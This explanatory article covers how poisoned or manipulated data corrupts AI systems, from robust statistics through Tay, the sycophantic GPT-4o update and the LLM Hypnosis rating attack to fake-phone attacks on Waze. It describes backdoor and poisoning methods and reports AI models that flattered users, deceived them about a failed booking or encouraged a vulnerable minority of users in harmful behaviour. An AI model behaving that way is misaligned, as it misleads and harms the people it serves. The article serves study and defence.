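# How Data from Connected Devices and the Web Can Corrupt AI Systems, and How to Resist It

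## How data steers a learning system, and what counts as corruption

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an algorithm fits a system's behaviour to examples, rather than a programmer writing out the rules. Spam filters are trained on messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on very large bodies of text. The fitted system, called a *model*, depends on those examples for nearly everything it does. When they arrive by the million from sensors, phones and web pages, nobody can check them one by one, and a person who adds false ones can change the model without touching its code.

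Many of the examples come from the *internet of things*, the equipment that sends and receives data over networks, such as electricity meters, road sensors, doorbells and phones. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, defines a device in its *Overview of the Internet of things* (2012) as equipment that must be able to communicate and may also sense, act on its surroundings, and capture, store or process data.

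Sensor data differ from a web corpus, the collected text on which developers train language models. A sensor produces numbers continuously without a human author, so someone can falsify its data by repeatedly reporting a wrong number, without writing anything persuasive. The device is usually cheap and sits in the house, pocket or field of someone the operator has never met. Anyone can write web text, which programs collect in bulk by copying millions of pages. A second thermometer nearby can contradict a false temperature reading because both measure a physical quantity, but most sentences on the web have no comparable check.

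### Training as an average

Inside a model are adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, define training as the stage in which a model learns parameters that minimise its error against some objective based on the training data. In the usual case, with N examples, the quantity to minimise is

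average error = (error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example N) / N

This sum contains no information about who supplied each example or why. Every example has weight 1/N, so anyone who supplies examples can influence the result.

The simplest example is a model made of a single number, m, which is an estimate of a city's temperature based on thermometer readings. Training picks the m with the smallest average error. If error is the squared distance between m and a reading, the best m is the mean of the readings, and if error is the plain distance, the best m is the median, the middle reading when they are sorted. Choosing between the mean and the median is therefore a choice about how to train the model.

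Statisticians had a formula for false data long before anyone worried about chatbots. In the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, and which Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, takes as his starting point, the data come from a mixture:

source = (1 − e) × clean + e × poison

Each training example comes from the honest source with probability 1 − e and from a source chosen by an adversary with probability e. The average error is therefore (1 − e) times the average error on clean examples plus e times the average error on poisoned ones. A training algorithm minimises this total, so it will fit the clean examples slightly worse whenever doing so improves the fit to the poisoned ones enough to lower the total.

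The share e is the *poison rate*, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) writes as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the dataset. The number of poisoned examples is the *poison count*. As a dataset grows, the same count becomes a smaller rate. For example, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.025 percent of a million documents and 0.000025 percent of a billion. Whether the rate or the count determines an attack's success is an open empirical question, because in experiments with language models, about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of very different sizes.

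Huber's adversary is fairly weak. As *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) points out, he chooses his false data without seeing the honest data, and he can only add to it. Kamath prefers to assume an adversary who inspects the whole sample and then replaces whichever items he likes, up to the share e. Both kinds of adversary can attack through connected devices. Someone who enrols a fake phone in a traffic service adds data, while an intruder who takes over working electricity meters replaces it.

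### One hundred thermometers

Suppose a city runs 100 connected thermometers. Ninety-nine read 20 degrees and one, broken or tampered with, reads 1,020. In the formula, e is 1 percent, so the mean is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,020 = 30 degrees. A false reading of 10,020 would raise the mean to 120, and a larger one would raise it further, without limit. The median stays at 20 in either case, because it depends on how many readings lie above and below it, not how far away they are.

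Even the crudest range check would reject a thermometer reading of 1,020 degrees. But ten thermometers that report 30 degrees on a 20-degree day pass any range check and still raise the mean by one degree.

The *breakdown point* of a statistic is the largest share of arbitrary false values it tolerates before someone can move it without limit. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. Some papers instead count the smallest share that lets someone do this, so *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives the mean a breakdown point of 1/n for n readings, which approaches zero as n grows. *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) attributes to David Donoho the result that no estimate of a centre can have a breakdown point above one half, provided that the estimate rises by five degrees whenever every reading rises by five. This condition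 excludes estimates that ignore the data, such as one that is always 20 whatever the thermometers report and so never breaks down. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) cites the common-sense version: "when more than half data are bad, one cannot learn from good ones".

How much protection a tolerance of half provides depends on how easily someone can join the sample. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) sets out Donoho and Huber's 1983 definition, which starts with a good sample and adds arbitrary values to it, as someone with a supply of fake devices can do. Suppose the city repairs its broken thermometer, so that all 100 read 20, and an attacker registers new ones that report 50. With 99 fakes there are 199 readings, the middle one is the hundredth in order, and the median is still 20. With 100 fakes the two middle readings are 20 and 50, and the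 usual convention of averaging them gives 35. With 101 fakes the median is 50, and the attacker can change it to any other number by having the fakes report that number instead.

He has not touched any honest thermometer, and the median has worked correctly. The problem is who was counted, which matters as much as the choice of statistic. A breakdown point of one half protects against a minority of participants, but where joining is free, one party can create a majority of *Sybil identities*, the security researchers' name for many fake participants under one party's control.

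False readings can shift the median even when they make up less than half of the data. The thermometers above agree perfectly, but real ones never do. For readings that scatter around the truth in a bell curve, Kamath gives the error of the median as a sum of two terms, one of order 1/√n and the other of order e. More readings shrink only the first term. If a tenth of the readings are false and all of them are too high, the median of the mixture settles at the point with 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent, of the honest readings below it. That is roughly 0.14 standard deviations too high, and collecting more data of the same mixed quality does not remove this error. Kamath adds that no other estimator can remove the second term either, since two honest sources that differ by that much can look identical after an adversary corrupts their data.

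When there are d quantities to estimate, taking the median of each separately lets the damage grow in proportion to √d, so for 10,000 parameters it may be a hundred times what it is for one. John Tukey's generalisation of the median avoids this growth, but it is intractable to compute for even a moderate number of dimensions. In 2016 two groups, including Kamath's, found the first methods that run in reasonable time and keep the damage nearly or wholly independent of d. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the clean data, such as that they follow a bell curve in every direction, and these assumptions probably do not hold for data from the web.

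### When corruption enters and what it changes

*Poisoning* is placing false or crafted examples in the data a system learns from, so that it learns something its makers did not intend. *Run-time manipulation* is altering the data a finished system reads while it works, without changing what it has learned. For example, someone can alter a stop sign so that a car's vision system takes it for a speed-limit sign. The methods can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a check of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) had been uncertain about. Researchers found that attackers had disguised 100 of them, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. Prompt injection is run-time manipulation of a language model. Someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came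 from its user or operator.

The distinction matters in practice for repair, because a car reads a stop sign correctly again once the sign is cleaned, whereas a poisoned model keeps its fault until somebody retrains or fixes it. But when a system keeps learning after release, the same data can be run-time data when it arrives and training data at the next retraining. In another example from Vassilev and colleagues, operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant, because the normal signals drift over time. An attacker can then feed in false signals that imitate those a later attack will produce, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and misses the real attack.

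Poisoning can aim at quite different results. *General degradation* makes a system worse across the board. The simplest way to get it is label flipping, that is, giving training examples the wrong labels, and Vassilev and colleagues note that this may take a large share of the data and usually shows up in the ordinary measures of accuracy. A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the *trigger*, is present in the input. Its measure is the *attack success rate*, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines for a classifier as the fraction of test inputs carrying the trigger that receive the label the attacker wanted. (There is also targeted poisoning, which changes the answer on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.)

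*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on two standard sets of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy. The backdoors succeeded in 96.7 to 100 percent of attempts, yet accuracy on clean pictures changed by no more than about one percentage point on the digits. The largest drop on clothing was 3.3 points, for one type of classifier at a poison rate of 20 percent. These are toy problems, and 20 percent is far more than an outsider could realistically place in a large web corpus, so the results are a poor guide to how much poison a real attack needs. But they show that a model can pass its ordinary tests and still carry a backdoor.

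This follows from the contamination formula, because clean examples almost never contain the trigger. The poison rate may be 1 percent over the whole dataset but close to 100 percent among examples with the trigger, so the attacker has a majority there. Fitting the poison barely affects the model's performance on clean data. Fitting flipped labels does hurt it, because each one contradicts many honest examples of the same kind.

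### Malice, accident and the early literature

This mathematics applies with or without an attacker. Kamath lists causes of contamination that range from a curator's errors to deliberate poisoning, and the same formula covers them all. Other writers separate accidents from attacks. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that involve no adversary from their taxonomy. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names noisy or biased data among the causes of hallucination (confident false statements by a model), which it regards as mainly a matter of reliability. The distinction matters for defences because accidental errors often scatter and partly cancel, though those from a batch of thermometers with the same manufacturing fault will not. An attacker places errors where they do the most damage, and moves them when somebody installs a filter.

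Research on hostile corruption began in computer security. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, when researchers used fake traffic that shared meaningless patterns to mislead a program that derived signatures of worms (self-spreading malicious software) from suspicious network traffic. In 2008 another group trained a spam filter on "spam" stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Both attacks aimed to degrade the system's performance in general. Backdoors came in 2017 with BadNets, an experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, which taught a classifier to give the new label to any image with the patch. Spammers had already tried poisoning a system in real use around 2016, when they sent millions of emails to shift the classifier behind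 Google's Gmail filter. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. But a filter that keeps learning from incoming mail, as Gmail's does, gives every sender a little of that control.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives false data a small place among the ways a system might become dangerous. It sorts these by stage, before or after deployment, and by cause. External causes are divided into "On Purpose", "By Mistake" and "Environment", while internal causes are changes the system makes to itself. False data belong under "On Purpose", since someone may train the system on wrong or unsafe datasets before deployment or lie to it afterwards. These two cases correspond roughly to poisoning and run-time manipulation. "Environment" covers remote possibilities, such as an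 AI extracted from an alien radio signal or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Bad data supplied without intent to deceive appear only in passing, among the internal causes, where Yampolskiy attributes the swearing of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to "learning from bad data". He allows that most problems would fit several of his categories, but this one would surely fit an external category better, because Watson did not write the data it learned from.

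## Learning from users: Microsoft's Tay and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A chatbot's users supply data through the messages they write and the ratings they give its answers. In March 2016 hostile users sent Microsoft's chatbot Tay messages that got it to post abuse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and then withdrew it because the new version flattered people. OpenAI had trained that version partly on the ratings of ordinary users, and reported no attack.

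### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched the chatbot Tay on March 23, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay posted on Twitter like a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay was posting racist and sexist remarks within hours, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

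On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", as eWeek reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), writing that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". On March 30 Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and Tay posted about drugs before it went offline again.

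In the best-documented method, a user wrote "repeat after me" to Tay, and Tay posted whatever came next (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016). This is run-time manipulation, because a program can repeat a sentence without learning from it. Microsoft could have stopped it by removing the repeat feature.

It is less clear whether users also poisoned Tay. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called the bot an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, in *TayTweets with Trolls*, wrote a year later that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive remarks of its own. But a bot can produce an offensive sentence that nobody dictated even if its model has not changed, by drawing on the message it is answering or on its original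 training data. Separating these explanations would require sending the same harmless messages to a copy of Tay saved before launch and to the version that existed after the abuse. The public record contains no such comparison, so it does not settle how much of Tay's behaviour was learned from users.

Sources also disagree about whether the Tay incident counts as an attack. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) includes it in a timeline of AI failures that is meant to exclude hacking and other intentional causes. Lee's word "attack" seems the better description of what the users did, although Microsoft had built a bot that let strangers dictate its posts.

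### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI explained its failure in two posts. The more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), starts with how the company trains its models. The model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

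The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people give to ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of truth or good judgment. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

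OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Neither post reports an experiment in which the company removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on those ratings. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to launch because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

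The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

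### From a slight preference to a large change

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can exaggerate a bias in ratings. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A *reward model* then learns to give each answer a score that accounts for their choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the scores satisfy

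chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects it. Nine raters in ten have no preference and split evenly, while one in ten always picks agreement. The agreeing answer then wins 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55 percent of the comparisons. The formula gives 55 percent when the agreeing answer's reward exceeds the correcting answer's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

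Next, training maximises the reward, subject to a penalty for straying from the original model. The ideal solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(b × reward)

where b measures how hard training pushes towards reward. In the example, each unit of b multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45. If the original model agreed with the false belief 20 percent of the time, it agrees 65 percent of the time at b = 10 and 93 percent at b = 20. The raters' preference is still only 55 to 45. The reward model has recorded it accurately, but maximising a reward is different from reproducing the proportions in which people voted.

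The size of the change also depends on how often the original model agreed. A model that originally agreed once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1 percent of the time at b = 10. More generally, Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly vanishes when the original model is confident regardless of what the user believes.

When training uses several reward signals, it follows their weighted sum. If, after weighting, the existing signals favour correcting the user by 0.1 and a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favours agreeing by 0.2, the total favours agreement by 0.1, and training now encourages agreement instead of correction. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that the update weakened a signal that had restrained sycophancy, though the company gives no weights.

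The mathematics assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. So human feedback can also make a model less sycophantic, as it did on most of these questions.

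Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be worse in this respect than paid raters' judgments. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that rewards will favor sycophantic answers more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will prefer to see it confirmed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for a related bias caused by shifts in the rater's own state.

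Users who rate answers are also a small and unusual sample. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that people can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1 percent of the bot's messages received one, and these clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the reactions and gave it a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and 28 percent with the larger. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat, and the chatbot's tone became bubblier. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the Love reward, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

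An average over all users can hide what happens to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one set of therapy-style conversations, only 2 percent of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the rest appropriate advice, much as a model with a backdoor misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, although nobody had planted one here. Another language model played the users, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would give such ratings.

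### Planting a false fact with ratings alone

If harmless ratings can shift a model's manner by accident, a hostile user might try to shift what it treats as fact. Users can rate only what the model has written, so Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, wrote prompts that made the model state a false claim in some of its answers, then rated those answers up.

They used Zephyr-7B-beta, a fairly small open model, and KTO, a method that trains a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned with claims about an invented animal. Before training, the model preferred the false statement to a sound one in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 or 65 percent, depending on how the attacker had written the prompts. When the attacker could also write the answers, the figure reached 97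 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

The group also tried fake financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, and varied the amount of ordinary feedback:

| Ordinary ratings | False news preferred, no poison | With 1,000 poisoned ratings | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9% |

Hilel and colleagues conclude that ordinary feedback does little to protect the model, though five times as much of it cut the rise from 58 percentage points to 41. In another test, 40 percent of 5,000 ratings rewarded code with a security flaw. The model then preferred the flawed code 53 percent of the time, up from at most 3 percent.

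Several features of these experiments favour the attacker. A poison rate of 9 percent or more is far beyond what one person could contribute to a service with hundreds of millions of users. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on the dataset that supplied the ordinary ratings, so those ratings hardly affected the model. It is also easier to make a model prefer the false sentence when it is given two than to make it write that sentence itself, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers asked open-ended questions.

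Laboratories might not train on ratings in this way either. Meta used Love reactions to train a separate reward model, which then scored the chatbot's answers during training. A false claim planted in that reward model would have an effect only if the chatbot produced the claim by itself, which it would hardly ever do for an invented animal. However, Han and colleagues deliberately left adversarial examples in their data and did little filtering, relying on the safety reward to offset them. Most commercial providers do not disclose how they process feedback, so Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that these providers may already have filters that stop their attack.

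The low overall poison rate in a real service offers limited reassurance, because an attacker supplies nearly all of the ratings on a subject that nobody else asks about. Backdoors work for the same reason. On a popular subject, honest users' ratings would counter the attacker's. The experiments did not include such opposing ratings, so their results apply mainly to obscure subjects.

### Defences

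One obvious response to Tay is to collect conversations and inspect them before the model trains on them. This delay would keep a crowd from retraining a bot in an afternoon, though it would not have blocked "repeat after me". Delay is also of little use by itself. OpenAI had time to examine its April update before release but had no test for sycophancy, the fault that led it to withdraw the update.

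OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Such tests can miss targeted harm. When Williams and colleagues ran published sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks on the model that had learned to exploit 2 percent of its users, it scored the same as before training. They suggest examining the model's answers to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, because the bad behaviour appears there.

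Filtering the ratings helped only partly in their experiments. In one, a chatbot had learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. The researchers used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of making the booking, which is harder to detect.

Limiting each user's weight in training, one way to cap any single source's influence, works best against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. If training counts at most five ratings per account, 250 poisoned ratings require 50 accounts. That stops a lone prankster, but not someone who can create many fake accounts (Sybil identities). The limit would not have helped with GPT-4o if, as OpenAI suspects, the bias came from a mild preference among a great many real people.

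That kind of bias calls for a change in the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In their worked example the penalty is 0.2, equal to the advantage raters gave to agreement. To apply it, the developer needs software that can recognise both the false belief and the agreement, and a model trained to raise its reward may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. If their conjecture about users who rate answers to their own prompts is right, developers could also reduce the bias by having other people rate the answers, but they would have to pay for judgments that users now give for free.

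## Fake phones on the road: traffic maps built from crowd data

Navigation companies build their traffic maps from data sent by phones they cannot inspect, so they cannot easily tell a thousand people from one person with a thousand accounts.

### From phone positions to a route

Google Maps and Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, infer traffic speeds from the positions that phones report. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) reverse-engineered Waze's method in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. Each running app sent its position every two minutes. Waze combined the speeds of the cars on a stretch of road into one estimate and coloured the road red if the estimate fell below a threshold. The threshold was 40 mph on a highway with a limit of 65, 20 mph on a local road with a limit of 45, and 15 mph on a residential street with a limit of 25. Waze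 recommended the route with the shortest expected travel time, so it sent drivers around a jam only if the detour would be quicker.

All of this assumes that phones report their true locations. Encryption does not prevent false reports, since it protects messages from outsiders and here the attacker owns the phone. Waze could ask for an email address, a text-message code or the phone's serial number, but an attacker can buy, rent or invent each of these.

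### What fake cars did to Waze

Wang and colleagues ran their tests on empty rural roads in the early morning hours and stopped whenever a real Waze user came near, which happened twice. One slow fake car was enough to turn an empty road red on the map, and this worked on all 18 roads they tried in five US states and British Columbia.

Real drivers make it harder. To find out how Waze weighs conflicting speeds, the researchers sent a slow and a fast group of fake cars past the same point and varied their numbers. The formula that fitted the results simplifies to

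estimated speed = (1 − p²) × speed of larger group + p² × speed of smaller group

where p is the smaller group's share of the cars. An ordinary mean would give the smaller group a weight of p, which is larger than p². Suppose three honest drivers pass at 65 mph and two fakes at 10. The mean is 43 mph, but Waze's estimate would be 56. With three fakes and two honest drivers it would be 19, and the highway turns red.

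If this formula is right, a minority of fakes cannot create a jam where honest drivers keep to the speed limit. Even if nearly half the cars on the highway were fakes reporting a standstill, the estimate would stay above 48 mph, and it would also stay above the threshold on the other two types of road. The rule works until the attacker has a majority, as does the median, which has a breakdown point of one half.

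An attacker needed little computing power to make fake cars outnumber real ones. *Exploiting Social Navigation (2014)* had already attacked Waze with "bot drivers", each of them the real app running on a simulated phone. Wang and colleagues could run only ten simulated phones on a laptop, so they replaced them with short programs that sent Waze the same messages as the app. One server ran 1,000 of these fake cars, using 11 percent of its memory and 2 percent of its processor. The researchers say they could easily run tens of thousands, but they did not run that many.

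The researchers drove the 1,000 fake cars at 15 mph along a secluded Texas highway for an hour. The road turned red on the map after five minutes and stayed red. The test shows that Waze accepted a thousand cars from a single internet address, but not that the fakes could outweigh heavy real traffic, since one slow car would also have turned an empty road red. In the closest test of that, three slow fakes kept a road red for 50 minutes while two fast ones, standing in for honest drivers, passed every ten minutes. The false jams did not appear on Google Maps, but false accident reports did, about two minutes after they appeared on Waze.

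Fake cars could also follow real people, because Waze showed users who was nearby. The researchers tested this twice on their own device, capturing 16 of the 18 positions it sent in one test and 19 of 20 in the other. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes Waze's later safeguards, most of which addressed this problem. By April 2016 the app was sending positions only while its user was driving, which cut the data on a typical user to about a tenth. After a news story that month, Waze encoded the app's messages, but the researchers decoded them within a day and the attack worked again. Waze then began to verify accounts by text message, and the researchers got past that with a temporary phone number. Removing usernames and account creation times did help, making it very difficult to follow someone from one trip to the next.

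Neither paper reports repeating the false-jam tests after these changes, so the published measurements come from the earlier version of Waze. The attack may well have still worked, since the researchers' programs could still reach the server. According to Sophos (2016), Waze said that no similar attack had occurred in the real world without the participants' knowledge. But Waze would not necessarily have noticed one, since its service had accepted a thousand cars from one address.

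### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

The artist Simon Weckert did something similar to Google Maps with real phones. He pulled 99 of them through Berlin in a handcart, and the streets behind him turned red on the map. WTOP's *Artist pulling wagon fakes out Google Maps* (2020) dates the walk to the summer of 2019. Weckert released a video of it the following February but kept the exact day secret so that Google could not trace the accounts. He explained in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that he had spent more than a year planning and gathering phones. He borrowed some from friends and rented others, and each had its own account and SIM card.

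Every phone reported its true position and speed, but Google Maps wrongly treated 99 slow phones as a queue of cars. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps displayed a huge jam on a street full of people on foot, though nobody there was attacking the system.

Google did not dispute the video. A spokesperson acknowledged in 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* that the service normally treats many devices in one place as evidence of a jam. The company said it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet recognize travel by wagon.

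Other parts of the story come only from Weckert. He told Vice that the cart would divert drivers and could cause a real jam elsewhere, but he published no count of diverted cars. Android Authority mentions, without details, that someone repeated the trick with about 20 phones.

Weckert reported that the phones had to keep moving, often up and down the same street several times, and that when a single car using Google Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze, 99 slow phones would easily have outweighed one car. Google Maps probably treated the car as stronger evidence, which is sensible because a car cannot drive freely through a jam, whereas a slow phone may belong to a pedestrian. However, one fake fast car might then hide a real jam.

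Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) cite the cart as an example of "road traffic poisoning". Strictly, it was run-time manipulation, since the map recovered once accurate data arrived. It would become poisoning if Google later trained a traffic-forecasting model on the false speeds.

### Letting phones vouch for each other

Unlike the thermometer that read 1,020 degrees, a phone moving along a highway at 15 mph looks normal, because real traffic jams produce such readings. Each of the 1,000 reports on the Texas highway was plausible, but they were not independent, because one group sent them all from one server. A filter that discards readings far from the rest would discard honest drivers' reports once the fake ones outnumbered them. Wang and colleagues add that if Waze ignored a road whenever reports conflicted, an attacker could shut down the service by sending conflicting reports.

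They therefore proposed to check whether the phones exist, using a test that two phones can pass only if they are physically close. The server sends one phone a random string, which the phone broadcasts as the name of a Wi-Fi network. The other phone has to report the string back to the server. In tests with two cars at about 65 mph, this worked 98 percent of the time within 80 metres and less than 10 percent of the time beyond 140 metres.

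Each success adds or strengthens a link between two phones. Over months, the links form a graph of who has met whom. An attacker can link his fake cars to each other as often as he likes, but to link one to an honest driver, he has to bring a real phone near that driver. A thousand fake cars therefore form a cluster connected to the rest of the graph only through a few real phones, which the researchers call gateways.

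An existing algorithm, SybilRank, finds such clusters. It first gives some trust to a few known points, such as the Wi-Fi networks of hotels and cafés. At each step, every phone passes its trust on to the phones it has met, in proportion to the number of meetings. If one of an honest driver's 50 meetings was with the attacker's phone, only 2 percent of that driver's trust goes to that phone in a step. After a few steps, SybilRank divides each phone's trust by its number of links, so that busy drivers gain no advantage, and ranks the phones by the result. Those at the bottom are probably fake. The algorithm has to stop early because, with enough steps, the trust would spread through the fakes as well.

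No public dataset records who meets whom on the road at this scale, so Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest users and added fake ones. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random fake user ranks below a random honest user, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Fake cars | Real phones used as gateways | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | above 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 0.5 |
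| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 |

The defence is strong against large groups of fake phones. It held up with one gateway even after 50,000 links to honest users, and error rates stayed low with fewer than 100 gateways. An attacker needed 60,000 links spread over 500 phones to hide 3,000 fakes even moderately well. Wang and colleagues also tried a second detection algorithm, which scored above 0.9 with one gateway and above 0.8 with 100, so the result does not depend much on the choice of algorithm.

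The researchers also call the defence effective against small groups, which seems overstated. An accuracy of 0.90 means that, on average, a tenth of the honest users rank below a given fake. Here that is 1,000 people, whom Waze would have to treat as suspect to catch 20 fakes. Even smaller groups matter, because one fake is enough to distort the traffic map on an empty road.

New users also look suspicious because they have not yet been near other users. Wang and colleagues suggest giving their reports less weight until they have made a trip, and doing the same for people who refuse the app access to Wi-Fi. This is milder than banning them, but drivers in remote areas might keep a low weight for a long time, and each honest report matters most on those roads. The service would also hold a record of which users had been near each other.

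The defence would probably not have caught Weckert's cart. His phones were real, and those he borrowed came with their owners' accounts, which would already have had links to other people. The Wi-Fi test could reveal that all 99 were within a few metres of each other, but phones on a crowded bus are just as close together. The defence still makes faking traffic harder, because each fake vehicle requires a real phone that someone has to carry around, rather than a share of a server.

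*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks (2026)* proposes a stricter approach in which trusted roadside units sign each vehicle's position, because vehicles that sign for each other can collude. The units also check that each vehicle's movements are consistent. Wang and colleagues had considered trusted infrastructure too expensive to install over large areas. They told Waze about their own proposal, but they don't report in either of their papers that the company adopted it.

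### Attacks on learned forecasts

Waze and Google Maps displayed false jams in current traffic. More recent research concerns models that learn from past data to predict traffic. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, attacked several such models through road sensors rather than phones. The attacker controls only a few sensors and makes their false readings resemble a real slowdown, which spreads smoothly from one sensor to the next. This multiplied the forecast error on the targeted roads several-fold but barely changed the average error over the network. The average is therefore a poor way to detect the attack. If 300 roads are equally hard to predict and the error grows fivefold on 3 of them, the average rises by only 4 percent.

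Training the models on attacked examples helped little when those examples came from the usual kind of attack, which changes each reading slightly. Zhang added a detector that compares each sensor with its neighbours up and down the road and passes the result to the forecasting model. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, this worked better even than training on the slowdown attack itself. But an attacker who also controls the neighbouring sensors can make their readings agree, much as fake cars can confirm each other's reports.

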